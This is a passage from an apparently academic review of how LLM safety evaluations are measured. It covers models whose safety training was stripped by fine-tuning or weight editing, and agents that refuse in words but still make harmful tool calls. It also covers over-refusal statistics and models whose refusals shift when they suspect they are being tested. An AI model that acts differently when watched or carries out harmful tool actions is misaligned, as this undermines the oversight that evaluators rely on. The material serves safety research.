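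A response that Llama Guard labels unsafe may not contain any harmful help. When asked for a guide to destroying evidence of a killing, the original Llama 8B began with a refusal but then gave tips. The version trained on true-or-false questions answered the same request with "FALSE". Llama Guard judged both responses unsafe.

Under the SORRY-Bench rule, a stray letter would count as a refusal, because it gives no substantial help. The same output can therefore raise a model's harmfulness rate with one judge and its refusal rate with another, although the model has neither helped nor declined. (One-word answers are not always meaningless. "TRUE" in reply to a leading question about women's intelligence could amount to agreement.)

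Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity alongside any safety score. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text, and high values suggest incoherent output. The researchers also suggest rewriting safety prompts in the format the model was trained on. That could give a better idea of the risk in actual use, but the model would then be tested on different prompts from the others.

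Judges can also disagree when the text is coherent. For the models trained on general instructions, the team compared Llama Guard's harmfulness rate with the compliance rate from SORRY-Bench's judge. Compliance was generally higher, which suggests that models often answered unsafe prompts in a harmless way. The two rates moved together less closely in the smaller models, perhaps because their responses were less coherent. In Llama 1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth training passes while compliance rose overall, so an analyst could conclude that the extra training had made the model safer or less safe, depending on which rate they used.

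The result also depends on the choice of prompts. After Llama 8B was trained on mathematics, Llama Guard rated its responses less harmful than the original model's on SORRY-Bench's prompts but more harmful on another set. This fits Khan and Hadfield-Menell's finding that domain models had the least stable safety rankings.

### Three kinds of safety-stripped model

Deliberately removing safety training changes scores much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) tested whether the result is also easier to interpret, using two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Kabir and Tiganj removed each model's safety training in three separate ways: further training on example responses, further training with rewards, and editing the weights.

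All six models with their safety training removed scored close to 5 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 when given direct harmful requests, but they differed widely on other tests.

| Model | School mathematics correct | Accepts invented things as real | Harmful compliance, second test | Compliant answers that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 83.8% | 60.8% | 23.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen, example-trained | 74.6% | 96.8% | 67.3% | 80.2% |
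| Qwen, reward-trained | 83.7% | 98.8% | 74.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen, weight-edited | 84.7% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 78.3% |
| Llama, original | 76.9% | 16.0% | 23.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama, example-trained | 2.4% | 98.3% | 46.0% | 67.1% |
| Llama, reward-trained | 77.5% | 97.0% | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Llama, weight-edited | 77.0% | 12.5% | 77.6% | 77.4% |

The example-trained Llama had lost nearly all its ability in mathematics, while the other two stripped Llamas did as well as the original.

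The models also differed in recognising harm. Kabir and Tiganj showed them harmful requests and asked whether each one violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The reward-trained models complied with such requests when asked directly, but they judged them much as the original models did. The example-trained models' judgements became much worse. Editing the weights somewhat worsened Qwen's judgements and barely affected Llama's.

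In another test, the prompt included a reminder to consider safety before answering. The reward-trained Qwen's harmfulness score fell from 5.0 to 1.0, the bottom of the scale, while the example-trained Qwen's fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. Kabir and Tiganj conclude that reward training preserved the model's awareness of harm, so the reminder could still activate it, and that example training destroyed that awareness.

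The Llama results do not support that contrast. The reward-trained version's score fell from 5.0 to 2.7 and the example-trained version's from 4.9 to 2.5, so the reminder worked about equally well on both. The example-trained Llama's drop may not reflect caution, since a model this badly damaged could score lower by writing useless answers.

The results also don't establish what each way of removing safety training does in general. Kabir and Tiganj trained each version once, and they did not fully match the two kinds of training. They had to continue the example training for longer than they wanted to bring compliance close to the reward-trained models' level, and this caused more damage. Some of the difference may therefore come from the amount of training.

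### Why equal scores do not mean an equal state

Even so, the experiment shows that stripped models with nearly equal harmfulness scores can be very different. One reason is that the scores are close to the end of the scale. For a prompt with discrimination *a* = 1.5 and difficulty *b* = 0, a model with disposition *θ* = −3 declines 1.1% of the time, and one with *θ* = −5 declines 0.06% of the time. Both would comply with about 99% or more of such prompts on a benchmark, despite differing by two units in disposition.

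Prompts that more models decline can reveal differences between the models. The safety reminder probably made declining easier, and it revealed a large difference between two Qwen models that had looked alike. Even without the reminder, scores were not equal on every test. On the second set of harmful prompts, the example-trained Llama complied 46% of the time and the reward-trained Llama 81%.

Models can also get the same score for different reasons. A model that recognises a request as harmful but complies anyway is scored the same as one that no longer recognises harm, though developers would have to repair them differently. When Kabir and Tiganj restored the original model's refusal direction, the weight-edited models largely recovered their refusals, the reward-trained models recovered some, and the example-trained models recovered hardly any.

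A third possibility is that a stripped model accepts requests of every kind. The reward-trained models accepted almost all questions about things that do not exist, and one claimed to have completed an action it had no tool for. If that habit explained their compliance with harmful requests, the score would be a poor measure of how they treat harm in particular.

Kabir and Tiganj tested this by training the reward-trained models to admit when they could not do something. Llama's acceptance of invented things fell from 97% to 2%, but its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%, so the two tendencies are largely separable in Llama. In Qwen, acceptance of invented things fell only to 79%, so the result there is less clear.

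### Willingness and ability

A model that complies with every request after its safety training is removed can still fail at the task. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) tested this with code models of different sizes on a sensitive programming task. After weight editing, refusals were at or near zero at every size, but the model with 3 billion parameters still trailed the larger ones by about 50 to 70 percentage points on the task. Editing could do little to improve its performance because it had seldom refused before and mostly lacked the skill to make the required changes to the code.

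This matters for comparisons because the earlier formula, *c* = *t* × *g* × *a*, multiplies willingness to go ahead (*g*) by ability (*a*). Suppose an intact model has *g* = 0.05, a stripped model has *g* = 0.95, and both treat every prompt as a request (*t* = 1). If *a* rises by 10 percentage points in both, the compliance rate rises by 0.5 percentage points for the intact model and 9.5 for the stripped one.

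The same difference in ability would therefore change the benchmark score 19 times as much in the stripped model as in the intact one. Differences in score could mostly reflect willingness among intact models but ability among stripped ones. That would violate metric invariance, and perhaps configural invariance if ability hardly affected the scores of intact models.

#### Multiplying knowledge by compliance

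Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measure the two factors separately and multiply them. They define the safety gap as the difference in "effective dangerous capabilities" between an intact model and the same model with its safeguards removed. An ideal test would ask realistic dangerous questions and compare the answers with an expert's, but they knew of no such test and thought publishing one would be a security risk.

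The researchers use harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and cyberattacks as a proxy for knowledge. They count whichever letter from A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so even a model that would have refused gets a knowledge score. To measure compliance, they use a separate set of open-ended dangerous requests.

In the Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing safety training hardly changed it. Most intact models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while stripped ones complied with up to 95%. At 95% compliance, multiplying compliance by accuracy gives 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81 for the largest. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the safety gap grows with model size.

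Guessing inflates these numbers. With four options, a model that guesses every answer at random gets 25% right on average, so at 95% compliance its effective dangerous capability would be 0.24. A standard correction estimates the share of answers known as (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, assuming that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses at random.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
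| Accuracy | 55% | 85% |
| Accuracy × 95% compliance | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy corrected for guessing | 40% | 80% |
| Corrected accuracy × 95% compliance | 0.38 | 0.76 |

After correction, the largest model's value is twice the smallest model's, up from about 1.5 times. This strengthens the conclusion that the gap grows with size, but the absolute values are hard to interpret.

Multiplication also assumes that compliance and knowledge are independent. For each request, let *C* be 1 if the model complies and 0 if it doesn't, and let *K* be 1 if it knows the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. The share of requests that the model both complies with and knows how to answer is

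E(*CK*) = E(*C*) × E(*K*) + cov(*C*, *K*)

The product is too high if a model tends to refuse the requests it could answer best, because the covariance is then negative. It is too low if the model mostly refuses requests it couldn't have answered, which makes the covariance positive.

The possible error from multiplying depends on the compliance rate. At 95% compliance and 55% accuracy, the true share is between 0.50 and 0.55, so the product of 0.52 cannot be far off. At 50% compliance and 60% accuracy, the product is 0.30, but the true share could be anything from 0.10 to 0.50. Multiplication is fairly safe for fully stripped models and much less so for partly stripped ones. For intact models that comply with 5% of requests, the true share can't exceed 0.05, but the product could still have a large relative error.

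These limits apply only if both rates are measured on the same requests, but the toolkit measures them on different question sets. A model that picks the right option in a biology quiz may be unable to write a correct answer to an open-ended request. Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy and warn that it may be too high if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones.

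Their own results suggest that multiple-choice accuracy misses some of the damage. On open-ended trivia questions, models stripped by further training typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals, though their multiple-choice scores had barely changed. Weight-edited models showed no such loss. Two stripped models could therefore have the same product but differ considerably in how useful their answers are.

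The compliance factor may also partly measure ability. The toolkit uses StrongREJECT's judge to code compliance, and in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study that judge assessed whether responses gave specific and convincing help. If vague or confused attempts get low scores, the product counts ability twice.

Judging both factors on the same responses avoids most of these problems. Kabir and Tiganj reported how often each model complied and what share of its compliant answers were valid. Multiplying the two gives the share of prompts that received a valid harmful answer, which for the weight-edited Llama is 0.776 × 0.774 = 0.60.

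The original Llama's compliant answers were valid 93% of the time. An analyst who assumed that the weight-edited version kept this rate would estimate that it gave valid answers to 72% of prompts (0.776 × 0.933), which is 12 points too high. The edited version's lower validity doesn't prove that it lost ability, because the original complied with only 23% of the prompts, and those may have been the easier ones.

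### Comparing a model with its own stripped version

Many studies compare an intact model with a stripped version of itself, which is called a same-lineage comparison. The two share their architecture, size and pretraining data, and researchers can test both with the same prompts, settings and judge. If stripping changes only willingness, *t* and *a* stay the same, and any difference in harmful compliance comes from *g*. If researchers compared a tuned Llama with a stripped Qwen, *t* and *a* could differ too.

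Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Refusal*, used this design to test whether stripping affects legitimate security work. They compared intact and weight-edited versions of a Gemma model and a Qwen model on finding and repairing software flaws. They scored each response by multiplying its coverage (whether it was usable) by its quality if usable. Because both factors describe the same response, the score doesn't require coverage and quality to be independent.

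In the main repair test, the two Gemma versions each attempted 177 patches to Java programs, 59 under each of three wordings.

| | Intact Gemma | Stripped Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 (30%) | 120 (68%) |
| Patched program compiled | 16 (9%) | 58 (33%) |
| Passed all tests | 2 (1%) | 6 (3%) |
| Share of usable patches that compiled | 30% | 48% |

Stripped Gemma produced more than twice as many usable patches as intact Gemma, and a larger share of them compiled. Much of the gap depended on wording. Intact Gemma produced 32 usable patches when the request used ordinary code-review language, 13 when it mentioned an authorised security review, and 8 when it used professional security terms. It looks like alarming words triggered refusals, although an unusable answer could also be a malformed patch rather than a refusal.

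The advantage did not carry over to other programming languages. With neutral wording, intact Gemma produced more usable patches than the stripped version in Python (68 against 61, out of 71) and in C and C++ (62 against 54, out of 65). Refusals probably don't explain the stripped version's lower totals, so stripping may have changed something besides willingness to comply. Li, Qiu and colleagues therefore describe their design as a matched comparison rather than a perfectly isolated test of cause and effect.

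#### Controls for other changes

A harmless control task can reveal some of these side effects, and a random edit to the model can show whether they are specific to removing refusals. *Ablating Safety* (David and Gervais, 2026) used both with three small Qwen models. It measured refusals, success on authorised security tasks, general ability, and unsafe compliance with requests outside the authorised work.

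| Version | Refusals on authorised tasks | Score on authorised tasks | Unsafe compliance elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Edited to remove refusals | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Edited at random | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| Trained on authorised tasks | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The targeted and random edits had the same effect on refusals of authorised tasks, but only the targeted edit sharply increased unsafe compliance. It barely improved the models' work. Ordinary training on the tasks eliminated the refusals and nearly doubled the score, with little increase in unsafe compliance. Models that rarely refuse authorised work can therefore differ considerably in how they respond to harmful requests.

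Each model received only ten requests outside the authorised work, so 0.47 corresponds to about 14 of 30. In an earlier trial with fewer prompts, the targeted edit had lowered the task score of all three Qwen models.

David and Gervais also propose rules for what researchers can claim from such results. If refusals fall but success doesn't change, researchers can claim only that refusals fell. If general ability falls too, refusal and competence may be entangled. If a random edit has the same effect, researchers have not shown that their edit targeted refusal.

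#### Stripping safety-pretrained models

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, tested whether refusals are harder to remove when developers build safety into pretraining. They took six models from Maini and colleagues' safety-pretraining project, each made with a different mixture of training data, and four other open models. They also made an edited version of each by changing its internal activity as it ran, leaving the stored weights unchanged. They gave each of the resulting 20 systems 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts.

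Among the safety-pretrained models, the one trained on safe text plus unsafe text rewritten in an educational style had the highest refusal rate on harmful prompts before editing, but it answered many of those prompts afterwards. Models also trained with refusal dialogues or tags marking unsafe passages lost fewer refusals, and the model trained with all of these lost the fewest. A model's refusal rate before editing therefore poorly predicted how many refusals would remain.

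Refusals of harmless prompts stayed low throughout, so the edit probably didn't simply change how often models refuse any prompt. But the judges coded only whether a model refused, so this doesn't show that the models' ability was unaffected.

Refusal counts varied considerably with the choice of judge. Two people labelled all 20 systems' responses to ten of the prompts and agreed on 195 of 200. On this subset, the refusal counts correlated with the human labels at about 0.98 when ChatGPT-5 was the judge, compared with 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for a phrase-matching rule. Another model judge's counts correlated negatively. The phrase-matching rule tended to overcount refusals because it flagged stock disclaimers in ordinary answers, while smaller judge models often missed indirect refusals.

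The team also asked models to judge their own responses. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 classified nearly all of their responses to harmful prompts as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not classify that way. This disagreement was larger for edited models. A judge whose errors change with editing would distort even a comparison between two versions of the same model.

The ranking of training recipes is less certain than the general finding. The team reported no error bars, and with 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. The human check was also small. Counts can correlate strongly even when judges disagree about individual responses.

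#### Is the stripped model really stripped?

Another problem with same-lineage comparisons is that the label "abliterated" describes an edit made to a model and doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped refusing. In Qwen3, one of the 20 systems in this study, the edit caused no loss of refusals, although earlier research had found Qwen2.5 highly vulnerable. Qwen3 may be more robust, or this particular edit may not have targeted what controls its refusals.

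*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compared older and newer models after weight editing to remove refusals. One editing method left an older OLMo model refusing 3.6% of harmful prompts and its successor refusing 65.0%. Even when the researchers repeated the same method on the same model, the remaining refusal rate had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points. The difference between two independently edited models therefore has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a 20-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

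A study that tests only one version of each model with its safety training removed samples one of many possible outcomes. Testing that version on more prompts would measure its compliance more precisely but would not show how typical it is.

In *Abliterated, but Better?*, Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026) encountered both problems with newer models. The pair, who run a security company, tested DeepSeek and GLM models as agents on two sets of cybersecurity tasks in isolated environments. They compared each intact model with a published version whose safety training someone else had removed.

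| Model and tasks | Intact successes | Stripped successes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, CVE-Bench (78 tasks) | 17 | 14 | −3.8 points |
| DeepSeek, CyberGym (120 tasks) | 17 | 19 | +1.7 points |
| GLM, CVE-Bench (78 tasks) | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| GLM, CyberGym (120 tasks) | 22 | 36 | +11.7 points |

Only GLM's advantage on CyberGym was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.037), and changing the result of a single task would have raised *p* to 0.059. GLM's two versions tied on CVE-Bench, but each solved three tasks that the other did not.

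Results from an outside provider reversed GLM's advantage. On the same 120 CyberGym tasks, the intact version succeeded 69 times and the stripped version 56 times. The choice of tasks can't explain the reversal, but the provider used a different scaffold, different grading and possibly different versions of the models.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed also looked for refusals by the intact models that might explain the stripped models' successes. In 41 cases across all their comparisons, only the stripped version solved the task. A language model that reviewed excerpts from the intact versions' failed attempts found no refusals. Most of those attempts had reached a length limit or had no recorded ending. The excerpts left out much of the text, so some refusals may have gone unnoticed.

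The researchers also did not establish that the published stripped versions refuse less often than the originals, so even a consistent difference in success would not show that removing refusals caused it.

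## Does a chat refusal score carry over to agents and other test conditions?

Zabihi and Pelaseyed scored their agents by counting finished tasks. A chat benchmark scores what a model writes, because a model without tools can only write. When a model can also act, researchers can score its words, its tool calls, the finished task or a mixture of these, and these measures can give different results for the same run.

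| What the agent does with a harmful request | Code from its words | Code from its tool calls | Code from the finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and calls no tool | Refusal | Safe | Not done |
| Refuses in words but makes the harmful call | Refusal | Unsafe | Perhaps done |
| Calls no tool but writes a harmful answer | Compliance | Safe | Not done |
| Starts the task, then declines to go on | Refusal | Unsafe | Not done |
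| Tries the whole task and fails | Compliance | Usually unsafe | Not done |

Agents often refuse a request in words but make the tool call anyway. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool that fetches web pages, and paired each of 296 harmful requests with the address of a relevant page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model fetched the page, it also refused the request in the same turn. The tool could only read pages, so these calls did little harm, but the same behavior would be serious in an agent that can send money.

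Counting only tool calls can mislead too. Mistral-7B fetched the page for 7.8% of the harmful requests, far less than any other model, but it often gave a harmful answer without it. The total share of harmful responses is

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

For Mistral, the total is 0.078 × 1.00 + 0.922 × 0.645, or about 67%, the third highest of the seven. A score that excluded answers given without a tool call would have ranked it safest. Mistral could use the tool, since it fetched the same pages for 95% of requests to summarise them.

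A score based on completed harmful tasks depends on a model's ability as well as its refusals. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, ran eight open models through harmful multi-step tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark for agents. Llama-3.1-8B ended 32% of its runs with a refusal and Gemma-4-31B ended 58%, so Gemma looks safer by refusal rate. But among runs that called the harmful tool, Llama met all the task's criteria 6% of the time and Gemma 59%. If every run that did not end in a refusal called that tool, Llama fully completed about 4% of the harmful tasks and Gemma about 25%, so Llama looks safer by completion rate. Llama's partial successes also matter, since its runs met 46% of the criteria on average.

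Llama-3.1-8B also refused only 7.5% of the requests in the single-exchange test. It may have begun the task before declining in some of its longer runs, though the two tests also used different prompts and tools. For the other seven models, the two refusal rates differed by at most about 7 percentage points.

### Requests that models refuse in chat and act on with tools

Several teams have put similar requests to models with and without tools. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two models on 1,500 generated financial scenarios, with the same prompts and rules in both settings. Both models always followed the rules in text, but violation rates reached 85% when the models had tools. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira found that every model they tested sometimes refused a request in text but still made a forbidden tool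 call.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, adapted the *Mind the GAP* design to measure how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over when tools are available. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: plain chat, chat with tools available, and chat with tools and more pressing wording. This gave 384 matched sets of three harmful prompts for each of five models.

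Each subject area had five tools, such as one for placing a trade and one for changing a grade. Each tool had a fixed rule for whether a call was unsafe, for example if it requested protected data or skipped a required approval. The team checked the models' tool calls but did not execute them. A language model labeled the chat refusals, and a second model gave the same label in 97% of a sample.

The table shows the results for the ordinary wording. The last column follows from the other three.

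| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Each model made fewer unsafe tool calls on requests it had refused in chat than on the rest, so a chat refusal helps somewhat to predict what a model will do with tools, though very little for Qwen. Chat refusal rates are less useful for predicting which models will make more unsafe calls. Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen made unsafe calls nearly twice as often.

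The more pressing wording raised Qwen's rate of unsafe calls on requests it had refused in chat from 52% to 66%, and Mistral's from 29% to 35%. It made little or no difference to the other models. The system prompt mattered more. With a neutral system prompt, Llama made unsafe calls on 37% of the requests it had refused in chat, and Mistral on 25%. With safety reminders, Llama's rate fell to 11% and Mistral's only to 23%, so their order reversed.

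#### What conditioning on a chat refusal removes

Gupta and colleagues calculate the share of requests refused in chat that the model then acted on unsafely when it had tools. They leave out requests the model complied with in both settings because that behavior is consistent, even if it is bad. Including those requests would mix a general readiness to comply with a failure of refusals to carry over. Dividing by the number of chat refusals removes the direct effect of how often a model refuses.

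It also means the models are no longer tested on the same requests. Llama's rate covers 292 requests and Mistral's only 167. If Mistral refused only the most blatant requests in chat, its 29% comes from an easier set than Llama's 23%.

Chance can also inflate these rates, because each rests on one chat run per request. Suppose a model refuses any request 80% of the time and acts on it the other 20%, with or without tools. It would make an unsafe call on 20% of the requests it had refused in chat, and these would count as failures of transfer even though adding tools had not changed its behavior.

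If tools made no difference and only chance were at work, the rate on refused requests could be no higher than the share of all requests that the model fails to refuse in chat. That limit is 25% for Qwen, well below the observed 52%. The other four models stay under their limits, but chance is unlikely to explain their whole rates, because each model would have to be equally likely to refuse every request. Running each chat prompt several times would show how much of those rates chance does explain.

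The wording changed along with the tools. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the other versions name specific ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the difference to the tools alone.

The results also depend on how an unsafe call is defined. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests, so false alarms are rare, but they may miss calls that look innocent and serve a harmful purpose. A model that makes no call counts as safe, whatever the reason. Mistral, Gemma and Command-R all made unsafe calls less often than they failed to refuse in chat, but the two tests count different things, so this doesn't show that tools made the models safer.

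Command-R's low unsafe-call rate partly reflects how seldom it uses tools. It made a call on 11% of the harmful requests, and all those calls were unsafe. On harmless requests it made a call 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama. Dividing each model's unsafe-call rate by its call rate on harmless requests gives 28% for Command-R and 35% for Llama, which are much closer than the uncorrected 11% and 29%. This correction is rough because it assumes that a model's general tendency to use tools is the same for both types of request.

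### Which part of the tool setting matters?

Rodríguez and colleagues studied the move from chat to tool use in steps. They kept each AgentHarm request the same and changed the instructions around it. In one version, the system prompt described the model as an autonomous assistant but offered no tools. In another, the model could see the relevant tools but was told to answer in ordinary prose. In the last, it could see the tools and was told to use them to carry out the request. The table shows refusal rates on harmful requests.

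| Model | Plain chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, prose answer | Instructed to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
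| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |

Describing the models as agents had little consistent effect. Showing them the tools lowered refusals in all eight, even though they were supposed to answer in prose, and accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop. In plain chat, seven of the models had refusal scores between 89% and 100%, too close to the top of the scale to reveal much difference between them. With tools, their scores ranged from 10% to 79%.

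#### Refusal on grounds of harm and inability

In chat, a model may decline a request written for an agent for reasons unrelated to harm. A model without an email tool, for example, may truthfully reply that it can't send emails. Rodríguez and colleagues sorted the replies that declined into four groups by the reason given: harm, a lack of tools or access, both, or none. They excluded only the second group from the refusal rate.

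Separating inability from refusal made little difference on harmful requests, where at most about 5% of any model's plain-chat replies cited only inability. It mattered much more on harmless requests, where Gemma-4-12B cited only inability in 45% of its replies. A simpler judge would have counted those replies as excessive caution.

The method works less well for the Llama models. In plain chat, Llama-3.1-8B declined without giving a reason in about two thirds of its replies to harmful requests. The researchers count all of these replies as refusals and say their rates for the Llama family may depend on this choice.

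The criteria for refusal also had to differ between settings. A language model judged the prose replies in plain chat, while a program checked whether the tested model had called the function that the harmful task required. If a failed attempt to call the function counts as a refusal, the refusal rates with tools are too high, and the true drop is larger than the table shows.

#### The same signal of harm, a higher threshold

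Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether models refuse less with tools because they no longer recognise harm. They found that the models' internal activity still carried information about harm. A direction in this activity that separated harmful from harmless requests in chat also worked with tools. It scored a random harmful request above a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model.

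Models needed a stronger signal to refuse with tools than in chat. At the same signal strength, they refused less often with tools. The gap was widest among the third of requests with the weakest signal, where refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

In item response theory terms, a request is harder to decline when tools are present, so scalar invariance fails within a single model. But adding tools shifts the model's internal activity in many directions at once. Equal readings on the direction used as the anchor may therefore not mean equal recognition of harm, a common weakness of anchors.

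Gupta and colleagues found that, in four of their five models, the activity they associated with refusal was weaker when tools were present than in chat. Restoring it to its chat level removed 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the other models'. Most of the removed calls were not replaced by safer ones. In every model, at least 80% of the remaining calls were still unsafe.

An agent's score may therefore reflect both whether the model acts and how safely it acts. The signal behind chat refusals seems to affect mainly whether it acts, so configural invariance may not hold between chat and agent tests. The evidence is tentative because the signal measured refusal imperfectly. Removing it should have made Qwen and Gemma refuse less often in chat, but they refused more often.

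The effect of chat refusal training on tool calls also varies widely between models. Nawal and colleagues trained seven models to refuse 80 harmful requests in plain text, with no tool calls in the training data. Harmful calls fell by 20 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and all three still used the tool for nearly all harmless requests. The other four models lost some or all of their ordinary tool use, so their results show little about refusal. Each model had only one training run, but differences this large suggest that the same improvement in a chat score could mean a small or a large improvement in an agent.

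### Scaffolds and answer formats

A scaffold can also change a score by changing the question that reaches the model. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, asked six leading models from February 2026 the same questions directly and through three scaffolds, collecting 60,112 scored responses. The models gave safe responses 75.9% of the time when asked directly.

| Scaffold | How it works | Change in safe responses |
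|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers each separately and combines the answers | −7.3 points |

The two small changes were statistically significant but fell within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as practically equivalent to no change.

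These benchmarks measure social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal (declining harmless requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinions). Only 125 of the 2,617 questions were unsafe prompts that a model should refuse, so the results mostly show how scaffolds affect safety scores in general and provide little evidence about harmful compliance.

Much of the drop under map-reduce probably came from a change in the test. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, but the parts that the model answered separately almost never included the answer options. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost. The fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing, so the missing options can't be the whole explanation.

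The average also hides large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

The over-refusal benchmark shows how a combined score can hide a drop in refusals of unsafe requests. Map-reduce raised the average score by 8.4 points, partly because GPT-5.2 refused 37% of harmless prompts, down from 57%. But Llama 4 refused 83% of unsafe prompts, down from 94%. Harmless prompts make up three quarters of the benchmark, so a 20-point drop in over-refusal adds 15 points to a model's score, while an 11-point drop in refusals of unsafe prompts subtracts less than 3.

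#### Multiple-choice and open answers

To study answer format separately, Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form and collected 4,400 responses. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers.

| Subject | Multiple-choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
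| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% |

The format changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on the facts about AI, for which there were only ten questions. It could also change which model came first. GPT-5.2 resisted sycophancy best in multiple-choice form, with 57% to Opus's 42%, but Opus did best in open form, with 75% to GPT-5.2's 60%.

A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. Anyone comparing published scores faces much the same combined effect, since a change of format usually brings a change of scorer. This matters in practice for base models, because testers often give them multiple-choice questions when they don't reliably answer open ones.

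An earlier version of the study used keywords to detect refusals in the over-refusal benchmark. The keyword rule agreed only weakly with the language-model judge that replaced it (a kappa of 0.35). Keeping it would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras explains that such rules misclassify the long reasoning of scaffolded models as partial compliance. In the judge-error formula, the false-positive rate then differs between direct and scaffolded answers.

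Gringras also estimated the reliability of a single safety score combining all four benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88. That is far too uncertain to justify using the combined score alone to decide whether to release a model.

### What a model takes the test to be about

A model's written reasoning sometimes mentions that the user may be testing it. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) found that refusals depend on the purpose the model attributes to the test. The study collected about 500 responses from Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful prompts that often led to such mentions.

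| What the reasoning mentions | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| No test | 34.7% |
| A test of what the model can do | 42.6% |
| A test of what the model is willing to do | 79.8% |
| Both kinds of test | 54.1% |
| A test of no particular kind | 77.2% |

These differences don't establish a cause, since the most blatant prompts might both arouse suspicion and lead to refusals. Zhuang and Aranguri therefore took responses whose reasoning didn't mention a test, inserted a sentence about one, and let the model continue. The model refused 48.8% of the time when the sentence said the user might be testing its ability to follow complex instructions, and 70.7% of the time when it said the user might be testing its ability to refuse.

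That 21.9-point difference probably overstates the effect of recognising a safety test, because a sentence about the ability to refuse is also a hint to refuse. With the more neutral phrases "for capabilities" and "for safety", the rates were 55.9% and 61.7%. This difference of about 6 points was still statistically significant, and a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed a similar overall pattern.

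Both models are instruction-tuned and reason in writing before they answer, so the experiment cannot show whether kinds of model differ in this respect. There are reasons to suspect they do. A base model has no settled role as an assistant that someone might be testing. A safety-stripped model might recognise a safety test and comply anyway, or respond strongly to the cue, as Kabir and Tiganj's reward-trained Qwen did when they reminded it to consider safety. An agent in an obviously artificial environment might treat a harmful task as a test of skill.

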